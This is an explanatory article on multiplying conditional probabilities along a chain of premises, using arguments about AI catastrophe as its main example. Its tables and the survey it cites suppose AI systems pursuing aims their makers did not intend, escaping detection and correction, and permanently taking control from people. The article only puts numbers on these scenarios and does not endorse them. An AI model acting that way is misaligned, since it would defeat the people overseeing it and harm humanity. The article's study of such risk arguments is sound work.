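# Multiplying Probabilities Along a Chain of Premises about Scientific Progress and AI Risk

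## What is a Fermi-style estimate of a chain of premises?

A Fermi-style estimate of a chain of premises is a way of testing an argument with arithmetic. A premise is a claim that an argument needs to reach its conclusion, and a chain is an ordered list of all the premises the argument needs. The person making the estimate gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true, and then multiplies the probabilities. The product is the probability that every premise is true. People apply the method to arguments about the future of science and of artificial intelligence (AI), such as the argument that AI systems will one day escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

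Fermi estimates are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for good approximate answers from almost no data. A Fermi estimate splits an unknown quantity into factors that can be guessed one at a time. Suppose someone wants to estimate the number of dentists in a city of a million people. If each resident sees a dentist about once a year, that makes a million visits. A dentist who sees ten patients a day, 200 days a year, handles 2,000 visits. Dividing a million by 2,000 gives 500 dentists. Any of these guesses could be off by half, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an estimate of 500 is good reason to doubt a claim of 20 or 50,000.

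AI forecasters use the same method. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) multiplied three rough figures: the number of synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in the brain (10^14 to 10^15); the number of signals each synapse receives per second (0.1 to 1); and the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to model one signal (1 to 100). The results range ten-thousandfold, from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, and Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. The range was still narrow enough to be useful, since a processor that cost about $10,000 at the time could perform roughly 10^14 operations per second.

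In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake applied the technique to factors that nobody could look up. He was preparing a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and he needed an agenda. So he wrote down everything one would have to know to predict how many civilizations in the galaxy humans could detect, and noticed that the items, multiplied together, gave the number:

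N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of planets per such star that could support life. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets on which life arises (f_l), the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves (f_i), and the fraction of intelligent species that send out detectable signals (f_c). L is the number of years for which they keep sending signals. Drake wanted to organize a discussion more than to settle on a figure, which was sensible because the later factors were guesses and largely still are.

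In the Drake equation, as in a chain of premises, each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. The factor f_i is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligent life, and f_c is the fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce detectable signals. An argument can be tested the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of its claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true.

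### Probability as strength of belief

An astronomer could in principle measure a fraction of planets by counting, but nobody can count the futures in which an AI system escapes control. The probability of such an escape is instead a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes a claim. Carlsmith tells readers to take the probabilities in the brain report this way, as levels of confidence and not as frequencies. A prize announcement quoted in the discussion of the online essay *Dissolving AI Risk* defines subjective probabilities as the odds at which someone would be about equally willing to bet for or against a claim. Someone whose probability is 0.75 thinks odds of three to one are fair, and would be as willing to risk $3 to win $1 if the claim is true as to risk $1 to win $3 if it is false.

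The statistician Dennis Lindley (1990) stressed that a probability depends on both the uncertain event and what the person judging it knows at the time. Two people who know different things can therefore give the same premise different probabilities without either making a mistake. The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability a person gives to B when supposing A in addition to everything else they know.

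### The multiplication rule

For three premises the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A longer chain goes on in the same way, each new premise judged on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true.

An example with two premises shows why the supposition matters. Let A be the claim that by the end of 2035 a fusion plant will have supplied a public grid with electricity for thirty days in a row. Let B be the claim that in 2045 fusion will supply at least 1 percent of some country's electricity. Using invented numbers, suppose the next two decades could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. A is true in 200 of these futures, so P(A) is 0.2. B is true in 60 of those 200, and also in 10 of the other 800, where the first plant arrives late but the technology then spreads fast. Both premises are true in 60 of the 1,000 futures, or 6 percent. The rule gives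 the same answer, because P(B given A) is 60 out of 200, or 0.3, and 0.2 × 0.3 is 0.06.

Someone who forgets to suppose A will use the plain probability of B, which is 0.07 because B holds in 70 of the 1,000 futures. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.07 gives 0.014, less than a quarter of the right answer. B is improbable mainly because A is, and the 0.2 already accounts for that, so the mistake counts the same difficulty twice.

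Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, guards against this mistake by stating in the premises what the reader should suppose. The paper gives a six-premise argument about AI catastrophe, and every premise after the first ends with a vertical bar followed by the numbers of the premises to take as true. Carlsmith grants that supposing these premises are true is harder than writing the condition down.

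People sometimes object that the premises of a real argument hang together, so that no one may multiply them like coin tosses. The objection is fair against the 0.014 above. It does not touch the rule, which nowhere assumes independence (that the truth of one premise makes no difference to the probability of another). The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). With three premises:

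P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)] = P(A and B and C)

Everything on the left cancels except the last numerator. If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), so multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives the correct result.

If one premise is true, a later one can become more or less likely. A working fusion plant, for example, makes a fusion industry more likely. One serious AI failure might be a sign of worse to come, but it might also scare people into preventing the next one. Carlsmith thinks high-impact incidents would probably prompt corrections, perhaps recalls, new laws or international agreements. The conditional probability has to account for both effects.

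The order of the premises does not change the product. Starting from B in the fusion example gives 0.07 × 60/70, which is also 0.06. Most people still follow the order of events, because it is easier to suppose a first plant and estimate the chance of an industry than the reverse.

### Finding the number

Few people have a probability in mind for fusion plants, but they can usually say which of two bets they would rather hold, and that is enough to get a figure like 0.2. The textbook chapter *Probability* describes a measuring device for this, a bag or urn containing known numbers of red and white balls, well mixed and identical except in color. Everyone agrees that the probability of drawing a red ball blindfolded is the number of red balls divided by the total number of balls.

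One way to find a person's probability for premise A is to let them choose between two tickets. One pays $100 if A comes true. The other pays $100 on the same date if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. Suppose the person prefers the urn ticket when 50 balls are red and the ticket on A when 10 are red. Their probability for A is then between 0.1 and 0.5. If they have no preference when 20 balls are red, their probability is 0.2. Because both tickets carry the same prize, the result doesn't depend on how much the person values $100 or dislikes risking money. For a conditional probability, both tickets are void unless the earlier premises come true.

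Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, describe how their group of decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute turned clients' judgments into probabilities. They recommend a structured interview led by a trained interviewer, partly because people bring biases to the task without noticing them.

The urn comparison has weaknesses. Some people prefer the urn simply because they dislike betting on unknown odds. Such a person might settle at 20 red balls for a premise and 70 for its denial, which add up to 90 instead of 100, so the 20 reflects that dislike as well as the person's belief. Philosophers also describe a monk who has beliefs but no desires, and so has no reason to prefer one ticket to another. Arguments about AI catastrophe raise the same problem for everyone, because $100 is worth nothing to someone who has not survived to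 collect it. The comparison has to leave out money there. *Probability* frames it as a question of which claim the person believes more strongly, that the catastrophe will happen or that the ball will be red.

### Why a premise needs a date and a checkable meaning

No one can compare a claim with an urn until they know what would make the claim true. If one person says there is a 0.9 probability that "fusion will become an important source of energy" and another says 0.1, they may not disagree about anything, because the first may be thinking of 2100 and the second of 2040. Setting a date removes some of the ambiguity, but the terms also need definitions, even when they are ordinary words. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, describes a bet made in 2016 that needed an arbiter near the end of 2021 because its terms didn't make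 clear what counted as "regularly", as selling, or even as a restaurant.

To catch such problems early, the guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends that people who write forecasting questions use a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly, since even with a perfect view of the future, people would argue over how to tell one AI goal from another. "Will the US decline as a world power?" also does badly. A better question is whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies by output before 2050. The European Food Safety Authority, which asks experts for probabilities when it assesses hazards, also requires a well-defined question for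 every method in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*.

However, a precise premise may not match the idea it was meant to express. The United States could lose first place in that ranking and still be the strongest power, or keep first place and decline. The claim about 1 percent of a country's electricity leaves out a future in which fusion mostly heats factories. If a precise premise covers only part of what its author had in mind, it is less probable than the looser idea, and this lowers the product.

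Carlsmith compromises on how precise to make the premises. The argument has a deadline of 2070, which many readers or their children should live to see, and one premise sets a threshold of more than $1 trillion in damage. Carlsmith admits that the premises are still too loose for a prediction market, where people trade bets on future events, but warns that overly precise versions can leave out relevant scenarios. Someone working through the argument alone can tolerate some looseness if they keep to one reading throughout. If "advanced AI" means something more powerful in the third premise than in the first, the multiplication combines probabilities from different arguments.

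### Why arguments about science and AI invite the method

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of houses and fires. There is no such record for a technology that does not exist yet, or for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Forecasters can't easily build up a record of their own either, because the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that people who forecast threats to humanity's survival learn very slowly whether they were right, and that good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcomes are hard to find.

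Risk analysts in other fields have also had to work with too little data and untested models. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a study of how to combine experts' judgments about melting ice sheets and sea level, reports that expert probabilities have been central to work on nuclear accidents, earthquakes and volcanoes for over 50 years. This long practice shows that people can use such numbers in earnest. But a guess about AI in 2070 is still not as good as a guess about a reactor, because engineers have watched pumps and valves fail and have records of how often.

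The other reason is that these arguments already come in steps. For a discovery to change the world, the research has to succeed, someone has to turn the result into a product at an affordable cost, and people have to adopt it. The conclusion may be unprecedented even though several of the steps resemble things people know about. Engineers have views on costs, for example, and economists have views on what firms will pay for. Some steps can also be turned into questions that resolve within a few years. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly shift the participants' views on AI risk.

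Separate numbers also help people discuss their disagreements. Carlsmith gives probabilities mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" conveys too little and gives critics nothing to dispute. Suppose one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 20 percent. They can't tell from these totals which premises they disagree about. If each assigns a probability to every premise, they may find that they agree closely on all but one, where the first person has 0.05 and the second has 0.5, and they can then focus on that premise.

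## How can generous estimates for every premise give a small product?

People can agree on every premise of an argument and still be surprised by the product of the probabilities. The table shows a chain of premises about scientific progress and AI catastrophe. The probabilities are made up for illustration and are not forecasts. Each one is the chance that a premise comes true by the end of 2100, assuming the premises above it are true.

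| | Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific research continues without a long halt | 0.95 | 95% |
| 2 | Developers build AI that can do nearly all scientific research | 0.8 | 76% |
| 3 | This AI makes science ten times faster | 0.7 | 53% |
| 4 | Some of these systems pursue aims their makers did not intend | 0.6 | 32% |
| 5 | People fail to detect and correct this | 0.5 | 16% |
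| 6 | The systems can take control from people, and do | 0.6 | 9.6% |
| 7 | The loss of control is permanent | 0.8 | 7.7% |

The product is 7.7 percent, so the odds are about twelve to one against all seven premises being true, even though six are more likely than not and the other has even odds.

Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, research continues without a long halt in 950. Developers build the AI in 760 of those, and science speeds up tenfold in 532 of the 760. The last four premises reduce the count to 319, 160, 96 and finally 77. In the other 923 futures, at least one of the seven premises fails, but no single premise accounts for most of the loss. The largest loss comes from the tenfold speed-up, which removes only 228 futures.

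Some of the 923 futures still go badly. In 19 of them, people lose control to AI systems and later regain it, and in 50, something halts research for a long time.

### The arithmetic of repetition

The effect is easiest to see when all n premises have the same probability p. The product is then p^n.

| Number of premises | Each at 0.99 | Each at 0.95 | Each at 0.9 | Each at 0.8 | Each at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
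| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% | 33% | 17% |
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 48% | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% | 11% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Small doubts roughly add up. If ten premises each have a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 10 percent. Larger doubts overlap more, so ten doubts of 20 percent combine to 89 percent rather than the 200 percent that addition would give.

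In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses two figures from the five-premise row. The post reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and it lists five things that could prevent this. Even if each has a 90 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all five fail is only 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about one in three. This is a fair challenge to near-certainty, because being 95 percent sure of a conclusion that needs five premises requires being about 99 percent sure of each, supposing the earlier ones are true.

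The calculation also works in reverse. If someone bases their probability for a conclusion on a chain of n premises, the nth root of that probability is the geometric mean that the premises' probabilities must have, which is the single value that would give the same product if every premise had it.

| Product wanted | 5 premises | 7 premises | 10 premises | 20 premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
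| 50% | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For the conclusion to reach 50 percent, five equally probable premises must each have a probability of 0.87, and ten must each have 0.93. If the premises' probabilities differ, their ordinary average must be somewhat higher. In the seven-premise example, the ordinary average is 0.71, but the product is the same as for seven premises at 0.69 each.

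An average probability of 0.93 is high for ten contested claims about technology in 2100, but not for ten claims that hardly anyone doubts. The table shows how much confidence in the premises a conclusion requires, and the reader still has to judge whether that confidence is justified.

### The argument from generosity

People often use this arithmetic against long arguments. A critic gives each premise the highest probability they find believable, multiplies the probabilities, and still gets a small product. The critic then reasons that the right answer can only be smaller, since every estimate favoured the argument.

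As mathematics this is sound. Let p₁ to pₙ be the right conditional probabilities and g₁ to gₙ the generous ones. If each g is at least as large as the matching p, then

g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

because raising one factor never lowers a product of numbers that are zero or more. The right-hand side is the probability that every premise is true, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on it. If all seven numbers in the example are generous, the seven premises are all true with a probability of at most 7.7 percent. That is a limit on the premises holding together, and the conclusion might still come true some other way.

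When a probability is a strength of belief, the "right" probability here means the number a person would settle on after thinking the premise through with everything they know, supposing that the earlier premises are true. The argument from generosity is attractive because nobody has to find that number; the critic only has to be sure that their estimate isn't below it. Two people who would settle on 0.3 and 0.5 for premise 5 can both accept 0.5 as generous, and so agree on the upper bound without resolving their disagreement.

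Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue partly in this way in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), they mean roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiply ten conditional probabilities to get a 0.4 percent chance of it by 2043. They invite readers who find these estimates pessimistic to substitute their own, but predict that it will be hard to get above 10 percent. They write that doing so seems to require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high".

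For ten premises to give a product of 10 percent, their probabilities must average about 0.79, which would be low for some claims and far too optimistic for others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that the difficulty of reaching high odds is "by construction", and that a framework with ten factors is almost bound to give low ones. So they ask whether theirs is fair, and name two mistakes that would make it unfair: overlooking parallel paths to the same result, and slipping back into unconditional probabilities. To show that they avoided the second, they point to estimates they raised or lowered because they assumed the earlier steps had happened. For instance, they think a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but would also run a higher risk of war.

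These are good checks, but an estimate can pass both and still be too low, so the argument from generosity also requires checking the size of each number.

### When a high number is not generous

An urn comparison can test whether an estimate is generous. Suppose a reader has given a premise a probability of 0.8. They can choose a ticket that wins a prize if the premise is true, or one that wins the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn with 80 red balls in 100 is red. If they prefer the urn ticket, their estimate was generous, but if they prefer the premise ticket, it was too low, even if 0.8 sounded high.

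An estimate of 0.8 is too low for a near-certain claim, such as that somebody will still be paying for scientific research in 2050. It implies a one-in-five chance that all such funding stops, which hardly anyone believes. If an argument has ten premises of this sort and the right probability for each is 0.99, the product is about 90 percent. Someone who never goes above 0.8, for fear of sounding too sure, gets about 11 percent, so their caution about each premise makes them 89 percent confident that the argument fails. The critical reply *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes Bentham's Bulldog as granting that "faux modesty" over enough stages can make almost any event sound improbable, an error that Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply at all.

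Much smaller errors matter too if they all point in the same direction. Suppose each of ten estimates is 10 percent too low, so that a premise that should have 0.9 gets 0.81. The product is then 0.9^10, or 35 percent, of its correct value. If five estimates are 10 percent too low and five are 10 percent too high, the product is 95 percent of its correct value, because the errors nearly cancel. Errors could cancel this way in the dentist estimate, since a wrong guess about how often people visit a dentist has little to do with a wrong guess about how many patients a dentist sees. They are less likely to cancel in a chain about AI, because someone who underrates the pace of technology will probably underrate it in several premises.

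A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's review similarly asks why it combines the five 90 percent estimates as if they were independent, when the commenter expects the mistakes in them to be correlated. In fact, the review states that each probability supposes that the other safeguards have failed. But the commenter is right that correlated mistakes are a reason to distrust the five estimates, and changing the rule for combining them would not fix this problem.

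Overestimates also compound, so ten estimates that are each 10 percent too high give a product 2.6 times too large. This doesn't weaken the argument of a critic who uses generous estimates, because a loose upper bound is enough. Nor does every estimate have to be generous. An estimate of 0.6 where 0.5 is right is 20 percent too high, which more than offsets another estimate that is 15 percent too low.

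### Splitting a premise

The number of premises depends partly on who writes the list. Premise 2 in the example, that developers build AI able to do nearly all scientific research, could be split into two premises: researchers find a method that would work, and somebody can afford to run it. Splitting the premise doesn't change its probability, so the two parts should still multiply to about 0.8 (for instance, 0.85 and 0.94). A reader who finds each part about as plausible as the original premise and gives both 0.8 lowers their product to 0.64.

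If the reader split all seven premises this way, giving each half the probability that belonged to the whole, the product would fall from 7.7 percent to 0.6 percent, even though the reader had learned nothing new about AI. Every number would still be at least 0.5, and the list would look more thorough.

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the essayist Hanania meets the same difficulty when he starts from objections to the case for AI catastrophe. He observes that skeptics need only one objection to be right. If ten objections each have a 20 percent chance of being right, the probability that the case survives is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. He then lists eight objections with probabilities between 10 and 35 percent, which he says he just made up, and these leave the case a 12 percent chance.

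Hanania acknowledges that people can divide the arguments however they like. His third objection, which he gives a 25 percent chance of being right, is that AI will not seek power unless somebody programs it to. He suspects that this is a special case of his second, which he gives 30 percent: that alignment, the task of giving AI the aims its makers intend, will be fairly trivial. If so, the third objection must fail whenever the second does, so its factor should be 1 instead of 0.75, and the product rises from 12 percent to 16. He also finds his first objection, about diminishing returns to intelligence, close to his eighth, that people misunderstand what intelligence is. If the first adds nothing once the eighth has failed, the product rises further, to 22 percent.

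He instead thinks that spelling out every way to solve alignment would make the case for catastrophe look weaker, because there are more ways to divide arguments than to combine them. That follows only if the new items add to the total probability. If alignment has a 30 percent chance of being trivial, the probabilities of twenty ways it could be trivial must total 30 percent. Someone should raise the 30 percent if a longer list reminds them of a possibility they had missed, but not just because the list is longer.

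Using fewer premises does not solve the problem, because a single premise such as "AI permanently takes control from people by 2100" has no steps to underrate but hides how much has to happen for it to be true. A better safeguard is to estimate a premise whole and then in two parts, and compare the results. If the whole is estimated at 0.8 and the parts multiply to 0.64, at least one of the three judgments is wrong, and the reader can look for it.

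### When the probabilities are not conditional

Sometimes the probability of each premise is estimated without assuming that the earlier premises are true. For example, a reader might collect ten probabilities from ten surveys that each asked about a single claim. Multiplying them could give the wrong probability that all ten claims are true, but the separate probabilities still limit what the right one can be.

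Suppose ten premises each have a probability of 0.95, so each fails in 5 of 100 equally likely futures. If all ten fail in the same 5 futures, they all hold in the other 95. If no two fail in the same future, the failures occur in 50 different futures, and all ten premises hold in the other 50. The probability that all ten are true is therefore between 50 and 95 percent. If the premises are independent, it is about 60 percent, much nearer the bottom of that range than the top.

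For any set of premises with separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Otherwise, the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false, and the probability that all the premises are true falls that low when no two are ever false together. The upper limit holds because the premises cannot all be true more often than the least probable one is. The logician George Boole had the idea in the nineteenth century, and the mathematician Fréchet (1935) derived the limits explicitly in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*.

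Philosophers later applied the lower limit to arguments. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) proved that if n premises together logically imply a conclusion, and each premise has a probability of at least 1 − ε, then the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − nε. In general, no better guarantee is possible. Suppes thought the theorem matched a common-sense suspicion of arguments with many premises, even when their logic seems faultless. His examples were overly elaborate arguments about politics, people's motives and circumstantial evidence.

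The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain reasoning around this result. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a conclusion can never exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. They note that a person reasoning from two, three or four well-supported premises is therefore unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion. As premises are added, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls. If each premise has uncertainty ε, that minimum reaches zero at 1/ε premises, which is twenty when each premise has a probability of 0.95.

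The lottery paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, is a case where the guaranteed minimum probability and the true probability are both zero. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but they cannot all lose. Multiplying the separate probabilities would wrongly give a 37 percent chance that they all do. Multiplying conditional probabilities avoids this mistake because if the first 999 tickets lose, the last one must win, so the final factor is zero.

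Suppes's proof that the guarantee cannot be improved uses a milder version of the same thing. He constructs a series of events with equal separate probabilities, each of which becomes a little less likely if all the earlier ones have happened. With ten events at 95 percent, the tenth has a conditional probability of 91 percent, and the ten conditional probabilities multiply to exactly 50 percent. If the failures always coincide instead, every conditional probability after the first is 100 percent and the product is 95 percent. Fairly small changes to nine conditional probabilities are therefore enough to cover the whole range from 50 to 95 percent.

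Adding up the doubts can also exaggerate the risk that the conclusion is false, if the list includes premises the conclusion doesn't need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises, whose doubts are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. They add up to 9/11, which guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 2/11. But the argument never uses the last premise, and it needs only one of the two middle ones. A refined rule from Adams leaves out the unused premise and counts the middle doubts at half weight, which lowers the total doubt to 3/11 and raises the guaranteed minimum to 8/11.

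Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, so it would be rash to believe it. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer because it does not depend on any single answer. Multiplying along a chain therefore requires checking, for each premise, whether the argument would fail without it.

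The argument from generosity requires conditional probabilities, because the product of generous separate probabilities is not necessarily an upper bound on the probability that every premise is true. If the numbers in the seven-premise example were separate probabilities, the premises' probabilities of being false would add up to 2.05, which is more than 1, so the lower limit would be zero. The upper limit would be 50 percent, the smallest of the seven numbers. The product, 7.7 percent, lies within that range and would be correct if the premises were independent.

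Schwartz and Sober discuss a legal version of this problem in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove breach of duty, causation and damages. If she proves each to a probability of 0.6, multiplying appears to give her whole claim a probability of only 0.216, which makes it unclear whether she should win. But if the 0.6s are separate probabilities, the probability of the whole claim can be anywhere from zero to 0.6. Evidence that a driver ran a red light bears on both breach and causation, so that probability could well be above 0.216.

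To get a single figure, someone has to supply the missing information about how the premises depend on one another. According to *Probable Probabilities*, calculating the probability of every compound of a set of claims generally requires the probability of every combination of true and false among them, and ten premises have 1,024 such combinations. For a chain, we need only the probability that all ten premises are true, which we can calculate from ten conditional probabilities.

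## How much does one low estimate change the result?

If a reader halves one probability in a chain, the product halves too, whatever the other numbers are. In the seven-premise example, premise 5, that people fail to detect and correct the AI's unintended aims, has a probability of 0.5. Another reader might think that people would almost certainly notice in time and say 0.05, which would lower the product from 7.7 percent to 0.77 percent. Even if that reader were certain of the other six premises, the product would be only 5 percent. Raising a probability that is already high has much less effect. Changing premise 1 from 0.95 to 1 increases the original product only from 7.7 percent to 8.1 percent.

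No probability is above 1, so the product can't exceed the lowest estimate in the chain. Someone confident that premise 5 deserves no more than 0.05 can therefore put the whole chain at 5 percent or less without estimating how much AI will speed up science. A high estimate limits the product much less, since a chain with one certain premise can still have any product from 0 to 1.

The ceiling of 1 also limits how much the product can rise when an estimate is corrected. Correcting a premise's probability upward from 0.8 can raise the product by a quarter at most, while correcting it downward could divide the product by two, ten or a thousand.

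### Varying one premise at a time

A simple sensitivity test changes one estimate, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the product. The table shows the results for each of the seven premises, using a low and a high probability that a reader might defend. These ranges are invented, like the original numbers.

| | Premise | Original | Low and high values | Product | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
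| 1 | Research continues without a long halt | 0.95 | 0.9 to 0.99 | 7.3% to 8.0% | 1.1 |
| 2 | Developers build AI that can do nearly all research | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 4.8% to 9.1% | 1.9 |
| 3 | This AI makes science ten times faster | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 3.3% to 9.8% | 3 |
| 4 | Some systems pursue unintended aims | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.6% to 11.5% | 4.5 |
| 5 | People fail to detect and correct this | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.77% to 12.3% | 16 |
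| 6 | The systems can take control, and do | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 3.8% to 11.5% | 3 |
| 7 | The loss of control is permanent | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 4.8% to 9.1% | 1.9 |

The last column is the ratio of each premise's high value to its low one, so it doesn't depend on the other premises. Premise 5 has the most influence on the result because its ratio is the largest. A reader with limited time for research would do better to study premise 5 than premise 1.

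The result, in percentage points, is also most sensitive to changes in the least probable premise. Raising a premise's probability by 0.1 raises the result by a tenth of the product of the other six probabilities, and that product is largest when the premise left out is the least probable. An increase of 0.1 adds 1.5 percentage points to the result for premise 5 and 1.0 for premise 2.

The table understates the total uncertainty because several estimates can be wrong at once. The product is 0.02 percent with all seven premises at their low values and 52 percent with all seven at their high values.

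### Disagreement about one premise

Two readers who differ only on premise 5 can get results ten times apart. *Dissolving AI Risk*, which Alex Bates posted in 2022 under the name Froolow, gives a less extreme example from survey answers. Bates asked people who follow debates about AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six premises, adapted from Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone has invented AGI. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

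| Premise, given those above it | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AGI with the intended aims is at first much harder to build than AGI that only looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
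| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

By the essay's own numbers, the fifth premise, on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, accounts for a little over half of the gap between 18.7 and 29.6 percent, though the essay attributes almost all of the gap to it. Replacing the full group's estimate for that premise with the experts' 75.9 percent raises the product from 18.7 to 24.9 percent. The other five differences are small, but four of them point in the same direction, and together the five raise the product by another 19 percent, to 29.6 percent. The fifth premise is still the best one for the two groups to discuss first.

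### When a reader is unsure of the low number

Many readers will not want to commit to either 0.05 or 0.5. Suppose a reader would give premise 5 a probability of 0.05 if a certain method of monitoring AI systems works and 0.5 if it doesn't. If they think these two cases are equally likely, given that the first four premises are true, their probability for premise 5 should be the ordinary average, 0.275. The product is then 4.2 percent, halfway between 0.77 and 7.7 percent.

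An example with two urns shows why. Each urn holds 100 balls, of which 5 are red in the first and 50 are red in the second. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn and then draws a ball blindfolded. All 200 balls are equally likely to be drawn and 55 of them are red, so the probability of red is 0.275, and a ticket that pays $100 for a red ball is worth $27.50.

The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, would set the ticket prices too low. The geometric mean of 0.05 and 0.5 is 0.158, which would make the chain's product 2.4 percent. It seems a natural midpoint because 0.158 is about three times 0.05 and about a third of 0.5. But someone who sold the red-ball ticket for $15.81 would lose $11.69 on average. The same rule prices a ticket on any other color at $68.92, the geometric mean of $95 and $50. A customer could buy both tickets for $84.73 and be certain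 of collecting $100.

A common refinement is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19, and 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 4.4, or a probability of 0.187. The two ticket prices now add up to $100, so nobody can make a certain profit. The seller still loses on average, because 27.5 percent of the balls are red, not 18.7 percent.

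*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who would bet on a claim at 1 percent and against it at 10 percent, but would take neither side in between. The essay argues for the ordinary average, 5.5 percent, over the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2 percent. The case for 5.5 is weaker than the case for 0.275 in the urn example, because refusing to bet between 1 and 10 percent doesn't mean the person considers the two ends equally likely. Equal weights are therefore an assumption. But once the person has chosen weights, the fair price of a bet on a single event is the weighted ordinary average.

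### When several numbers are uncertain

Suppose a reader is also unsure of premise 4 and thinks its probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, which average to the original 0.6. If the doubts about premises 4 and 5 are independent, their probabilities are equally likely to multiply to 0.015, 0.045, 0.15 or 0.45. These four products average 0.165, which equals 0.6 × 0.275, so the chain's product stays at 4.2 percent.

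The general rule, for uncertain factors X and Y whose uncertainties are independent, is:

average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y)

The same holds for any number of factors, so being unsure of the numbers is not by itself a reason to lower the product, as long as each number is a fair average. This assumes the numbers vary independently. If those for premises 4 and 5 were always both high or both low, the product would be 5.9 percent.

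The average stays the same, but the separate results are spread unevenly around it. With the other five premises included, the four combinations give 0.4, 1.1, 3.8 and 11.5 percent. The 11.5 percent result raises the average to 4.2 percent, which is above the other three.

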